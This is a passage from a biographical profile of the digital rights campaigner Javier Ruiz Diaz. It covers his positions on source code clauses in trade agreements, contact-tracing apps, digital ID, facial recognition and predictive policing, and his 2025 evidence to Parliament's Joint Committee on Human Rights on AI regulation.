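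By 2021 he had a narrower and better objection. He told the committee that the exceptions let a regulator demand code in a particular case but did not let governments make general policy. On his reading, a regulator investigating one lender could see its scoring software, but a law requiring every lender to disclose its algorithm might breach the treaty. He had also found little evidence of forced disclosure outside China. When he and others asked British officials why the Japan deal needed the clause, the officials said they did not expect Japan to demand anyone's code but wanted to build a global consensus. He thought this was a poor reason to accept the risk.

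Jones said that experts had not agreed how to regulate algorithms, so negotiators were writing exceptions without knowing what regulators would need. A month later, a study by the researcher Kristina Irion supported the concern, finding that such a clause restricts the EU's right to regulate AI in several important ways, according to the University of Amsterdam's *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation* (2021). The exception for procurement does not cover software that banks or employers use.

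The US government had done most to promote these rules, but it later withdrew its support for the data flow and source code proposals in the WTO talks. BEUC (2024), the European consumer organisation, joined other groups in urging governments to reconsider their own policies. The UK nevertheless joined the CPTPP in December 2024. Ruiz Diaz raised source code again in evidence to Parliament in 2025.

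### Contact tracing and departure from ORG

Ruiz Diaz was still ORG's policy director on 2 April 2020, according to the author's note to Ruiz (2020) in *Containing Covid-19*, which also listed him as available for consultancy. He had left the post by 27 January 2021, when he introduced himself to the trade committee as ORG's former policy director and an independent consultant on digital trade, working with civil society and consumer groups. ORG published the Japan briefing between those dates under his name but without a job title, so he may have written it as a consultant.

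He wrote two articles on tracing the contacts of people with Covid-19. An undated profile on the site Bot Populi, which also calls him a former policy director, lists "Contact-Tracing Apps: No Substitute for Public Healthcare Interventions", whose title states his position. In the other article, written for the site about:intel in April 2020, he explained his reasoning in more detail and compared four ways of using phone data.

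European phone companies were giving governments anonymised figures on how crowds moved. South Korea's authorities could get an individual's location from phone companies in about ten minutes. Israel had begun using its security service's secret store of location records on millions of people for contact tracing. Singapore had a voluntary app that recorded nearby phones by Bluetooth without tracking where anyone went. Ruiz Diaz pointed out that the UK could copy Israel with few legal changes, because British agencies had collected communications data in bulk for decades.

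He thought anonymised data and a voluntary app were proportionate, but criticised the government for not revealing who was building the British app or how it would work. He also questioned whether these measures would help. The app's researchers thought 60% of the population would have to use it, many old people had no smartphone, and phone mast data might be too imprecise to show who had met whom. Automated enforcement also would not distinguish someone who was stubborn from someone who could not afford to stay at home. He was willing to consider a role for the intelligence agencies, which was more surprising given his arguments over bulk powers in 2016. He wrote that one could argue the crisis was a chance to make them more accountable as public bodies with human rights duties, instead of relying even more on commercial surveillance.

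### Advisory and academic posts

Ruiz Diaz has held at least seven outside posts. The dates below are the earliest documented, and he may have started earlier. Information on several posts comes from the chair's introduction in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), and the undated posts are from his Open Rights Group profile.

| Body | What it does | His role |
|---|---|---|
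| Expert Advisory Group on Digital Trade | Advises the UK government on digital trade | Member by April 2020 |
| Trade Advisory Group on Intellectual Property | Advises the UK government on intellectual property in trade | Member, undated |
| Intellectual property policy insight forum | Discusses policy with the Department for Business and Trade | Member by October 2025 |
| Consumers International | Brings together consumer groups worldwide | Senior adviser, undated |
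| Sussex Centre for Law and Technology | Researches technology law at the University of Sussex | Associate by October 2025 |
| Centre for Inclusive Trade Policy | Researches trade policy, led from Sussex | Associate by October 2025 |
| ORG's Advisory Council | Gives ORG expert advice | Member after leaving its staff, undated |

His biographies do not explain how any of these bodies chose him. The government posts gave him, a declared opponent of digital trade rules, some access to the officials who negotiated them, but perhaps not on telecoms and technology, where he most needed it. By November 2020 only businesses had seats on the government's trade advisory group for that sector (University of Sussex, 2020). The intellectual property group did cover another part of his Japan briefing, on the digital locks that stop people from copying or altering products. Canadian farmers feared that similar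 treaty clauses on digital locks would stop them from repairing their own tractors, and he wanted the government to make sure the Japan deal did not obstruct a "right to repair" in the UK.

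## Amnesty International UK and the 2025 evidence on AI

By September 2025 Ruiz Diaz was technology and human rights lead at Amnesty International UK. The earliest dated record of him there is a press release on digital ID cards, listed under 26 September 2025 in Amnesty International UK's *Technology and Human Rights*. He may have started earlier.

The government had just announced that all working adults would need a digital ID by the end of the Parliament, and presented the scheme as a way to crack down on illegal immigration. Amnesty International UK's *‘Serious concern’ ID card scheme will put people’s vital information at risk* consists almost entirely of Ruiz Diaz's response. He said that ministers had not made the case for the scheme and had offered only generalities about the lack of ID cards making the UK more attractive to migrants than France. He expected the cards to create new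 risks of discrimination and to worsen racialised policing. He also said that many older people would be unable to register, and that the linked databases behind the card would be a "honeypot" for hackers. His objection to "forcing everyone in the UK" to carry a digital ID overstated the plan, which was for working adults.

The government has since backtracked. According to Liberty's *Digital ID*, it now claims that the ID will not be mandatory and will focus on access to public services. That addresses his complaint about compulsion, but not his worry about the databases.

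Amnesty's other statements are a poor guide to Ruiz Diaz's views unless they name him. In June 2026 Amnesty International UK criticised the government's decision to ban or restrict under-16s' use of social media, and asked it to regulate manipulative design and the profiling of children instead. The release quotes only the chief executive, Kerry Moscogiuri, who called the ban "the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription".

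In this field, Amnesty UK works mainly on the automation of social security and on predictive policing, which uses past data to estimate where crime will happen or who will commit it. In its research on benefits, it blames the Department for Work and Pensions for relying too much on technology to cut costs. Imogen Richmond-Bishop, an Amnesty researcher quoted by Amnesty International USA, said the system was dehumanising people already struggling to meet basic needs. In June 2026, Amnesty called for a ban on widespread risk profiling in policing, social security and migration, according to Amnesty International USA.

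### Evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights

In July 2025 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, began an inquiry into whether existing law protected people's rights from AI. Ruiz Diaz gave evidence on 29 October alongside Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch, Alex Pirlot de Corbion of Privacy International and tèmítópé lasade-anderson of Glitch, a charity that works on technology and discrimination against black women. The committee published an uncorrected transcript, which neither witnesses nor members had yet had a chance to correct, so his exact wording is uncertain in places.

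The chair, Lord Alton, asked for examples of AI breaching human rights in the UK. Ruiz Diaz left most of the cases to the other witnesses and Amnesty's written submission, and spoke about what he thought was new. He complained that people treat AI as an unstoppable force to which human rights must give way. He also said that a language model can sometimes work out where a photograph was taken. This could expose someone who had reported an abuse anonymously, but it could also help investigators find where the abuse happened.

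#### Probabilities treated as facts

In his most original point, Ruiz Diaz said policymakers had not caught up with the statistical thinking behind systems such as facial recognition. Facial recognition estimates how closely a face resembles one on a list; it does not establish who someone is. Whoever runs the system decides how close a match must be to trigger an alert, and some alerts will be wrong. Policymakers accept a certain level of error when they adopt a system, but a person who loses benefits or is taken to a police station is told that the authorities know something when they only think it likely.

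An example shows why the error matters at scale. Carlo told the committee that police had scanned about 3 million faces so far that year. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that 300 of those people were on a police watchlist, and that the system flagged 90% of them and one in 10,000 of everyone else. It would flag 270 people who were on the list and about 300 who were not. More than half of its alerts would be false, even though it would correctly clear 99.99% of the people who were not on the list.

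The police could then insist on a closer match. If that reduced false alerts to one in 100,000 but also reduced the share of listed people spotted to 70%, the system would flag 210 people correctly and about 30 wrongly, and miss 90 people on the list, up from 30. Better technology can reduce both kinds of error, but at any given level of quality someone has to choose which to reduce, and Ruiz Diaz wanted that choice made openly.

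Carlo cited a real figure that sounds similar, saying that fewer than one scan in 1,000 led to a positive identification and an arrest. This measures how many people the police scan for each arrest, not how often the system is wrong, since most passers-by aren't on any list.

The harm from a false alert depends on what officials do next. An officer can compare the faces and let the person go, although Carlo described a man whom police at London Bridge held for about half an hour and nearly arrested. Ruiz Diaz doubted that human checks were enough. He warned against using a person "as a rubber stamp" and wanted officials to examine closely how a decision was reached.

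#### Biased data and proxies

He said predictive policing builds the bias of racist policing into an automated system. Police records show where officers went and whom they stopped, as well as where crime took place. Software that learns from these records will tend to send officers back to the same neighbourhoods, where they will record more offences. He called this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the police would have to change their practice before anyone could collect better data.

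Taken alone, this is a reason to reform the police first, not to ban the software permanently. Amnesty also bases its call for a ban on its view that profiling people in this way breaches international human rights law. In a response to a Home Office consultation, Gikay (2026), an academic at Brunel University, criticised both blanket bans on facial recognition in public spaces and Amnesty's 2025 proposal to prohibit predictive policing tools.

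Removing race or age from the data does not solve the problem, because other details can stand in for them. Ruiz Diaz explained that the person affected is then targeted for "something else" that the machine has found, which makes discrimination hard to prove. He used a case that Carlo had raised, of a young woman whom a scoring system would never have offered a liver transplant. It was not the best example, since on Carlo's account the obstacle was her age itself. A tool at Durham Constabulary that Carlo described is a better one. It estimated whether suspects would reoffend, to help decide whether to prosecute them or offer rehabilitation. It gave significant weight to their postcodes, which can reveal a good deal about class and ethnicity.

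He also complained that chatbots and avatars were replacing staff in the benefits system and could not give vulnerable people, or those with complicated cases, what they needed.

#### The "dumping ground"

He also worried about social scoring, which he described as judging people on their profile rather than on evidence. The EU's AI Act prohibits some forms of it. Ruiz Diaz feared that the UK might become a "dumping ground" for technologies that nearby countries had banned.

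He did not name a product that had come to the UK for this reason, so this was a prediction. The JCHR later confirmed the legal gap he described, finding that UK law had no prohibitions like those the committee was recommending, although public bodies already used AI for predictive policing, detecting benefit fraud and identifying passers-by in public places.

### Lord Sewell's and Afzal Khan's questions

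Lord Sewell of Sanderstead, a Conservative peer, thought the witnesses were too negative. He said the police already use human judgement to profile people when they look for those responsible for knife crime in London, and asked whether accurate facial recognition would not be fairer than an officer's instinct. He also asked why human rights groups did not argue for more AI.

Ruiz Diaz accepted that better data can reduce discrimination in some contexts. But he said that Amnesty regards facial recognition as a tool of mass surveillance that is "fundamentally incompatible with human rights" however well it works. A discriminatory system is worse, but removing the discrimination would leave the surveillance in place. Carlo made the same argument by asking the committee to imagine police taking a fingerprint from everyone who passed through Westminster station and promising to throw it away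 afterwards. She readily conceded that the Metropolitan Police's system had become much more accurate.

This explains why accuracy would not satisfy Amnesty, but it does not answer Lord Sewell, who had asked for a comparison with what officers do now. Nobody on the panel offered evidence on whether officers stop fewer innocent people, or fewer black people, with the technology than without it. Ruiz Diaz's remarks on proxies are a partial reply, since the basis for a machine's output may be harder to uncover than an officer's reasons. The remarks apply less well to facial recognition, where the police at least know whose picture the system has matched.

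He also left the boundary of the principle unclear. Lord Alton asked him whether facial recognition was fundamentally incompatible with human rights. He answered that *mass* facial recognition was, and that one could work back from there to see whether some uses were compatible, but he did not suggest any. Parliament will probably have to be more exact. The King's Speech of May 2026 confirmed that the Police Reform Bill would contain a legal framework for police use of the technology, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*. A coalition of campaign groups responded by asking for its use to be limited to "strictly necessary and proportionate" cases.

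Afzal Khan, a Labour MP, asked how easily people harmed by AI could get redress and whether there should be a dedicated regulator or ombudsman. Ruiz Diaz said the situation on redress was "not good at all". He said people could hardly ever find out how a system had reached a decision or which data it had used, and he wanted them to have specific rights to that information. He also wanted the public to help design systems, and praised Taiwan for involving people in drafting legislation. These measures might prevent some harm or help someone build a case, but he did not say who should hear the case or what the person should receive.

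Ruiz Diaz would not commit to a position on an AI regulator, even after Lord Alton repeated the question. He had opposed a single AI watchdog in his evidence to the Lords in 2017. Now he said he was "not 100% sure" of Amnesty's position and doubted that one body could deal with everything from facial recognition to benefits. He pointed to Ofcom, which had needed a huge number of staff to enforce the Online Safety Act and had to make judgements about free expression that he thought should probably be made elsewhere. He also called water regulation "an absolute failure". He said any regulator would need a great deal of money, clear instructions and someone to hold it to account.

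His answer was honest but not very useful to a committee that had to choose. His concern about money was well founded. In February 2026, regulators told the same inquiry that they needed more funding and closer cooperation, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. At least 13 regulators already had some responsibility for AI.

### His recommendations and the committee's report

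Tom Gordon, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked each witness for one or two recommendations. Ruiz Diaz offered four:

- **New protections.** The law should give people specific safeguards against AI, beyond those in existing data protection and equality law.
- **Red lines.** The law should forbid some uses outright, "maybe facial recognition and social scoring", while still allowing research on the technology.
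- **Less commercial secrecy.** Companies should not be able to use confidentiality to keep outsiders from examining their systems. He brought up the source code clauses in trade agreements, which he had fought since 2018.
- **Broad use of the Council of Europe's AI convention.** The UK should do more than the minimum that this human rights treaty requires, especially about private companies that supply AI systems.

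The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026, after ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. The committee called the existing law "patchy and confused" and asked for a dedicated AI Bill.

In its report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights agreed with him on much of this. It wanted Parliament to prohibit some uses of AI as incompatible with human rights, and to make organisations disclose when and how they use systems that significantly affect people. It also wanted stronger rules on automated decisions. The committee said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" did not amount to meaningful involvement, which is close to what he had said about rubber stamps. Rijo (2026) reported in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer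 MPs and peers on AI* that the Bill was also meant to give full effect to the Council of Europe convention, which the UK has signed but not ratified.

The committee proposed banning the use of AI for subliminal techniques, emotional inference and "inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data", with a public consultation on the details. This was more cautious than Amnesty's position, because the word "inappropriate" could allow police facial recognition to continue. The committee was much bolder than Amnesty in also wanting to prohibit very powerful AI systems that risked causing widespread harm, including by escaping human control, which Ruiz Diaz had not raised.

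The committee's report gave Khan a much clearer answer than the witness had. The committee recommended a single, independent AI regulator with statutory powers to set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. It also wanted the most demanding duties to fall on whoever was best able to prevent harm, often the developer rather than the hospital or council buying the system. This partly met Ruiz Diaz's request for rules on private suppliers. The committee also addressed secrecy by asking for mandatory transparency throughout the life of an AI system, though its published summary does not mention trade agreements.

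This agreement is not good evidence that he persuaded the committee, because Carlo and lasade-anderson also asked for red lines and new legislation at the same hearing, and Pirlot de Corbion asked for binding rules on both public bodies and companies.

The government had promised legislation on the most powerful AI models in July 2024 but had not introduced an AI Bill by the time the committee reported. Nine days after the report came out, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, wrote to the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee about the government's approach. Narayan (2026) said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which neither accepts nor rules out a Bill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its own report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. It lists the lack of statutory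 powers to gain access to AI models among the gaps in British regulation, a problem Ruiz Diaz had been raising in other forms for years.

The government's reply to the JCHR was due by 14 November 2026 but had not appeared by 1 December, when ORG published a letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) called for a Bill that would ban technologies fundamentally incompatible with human rights, create an independent regulator and ratify the convention. All three witnesses who had sat beside Ruiz Diaz signed it, as did Killock for ORG, but neither Ruiz Diaz nor Amnesty is among the signatories.
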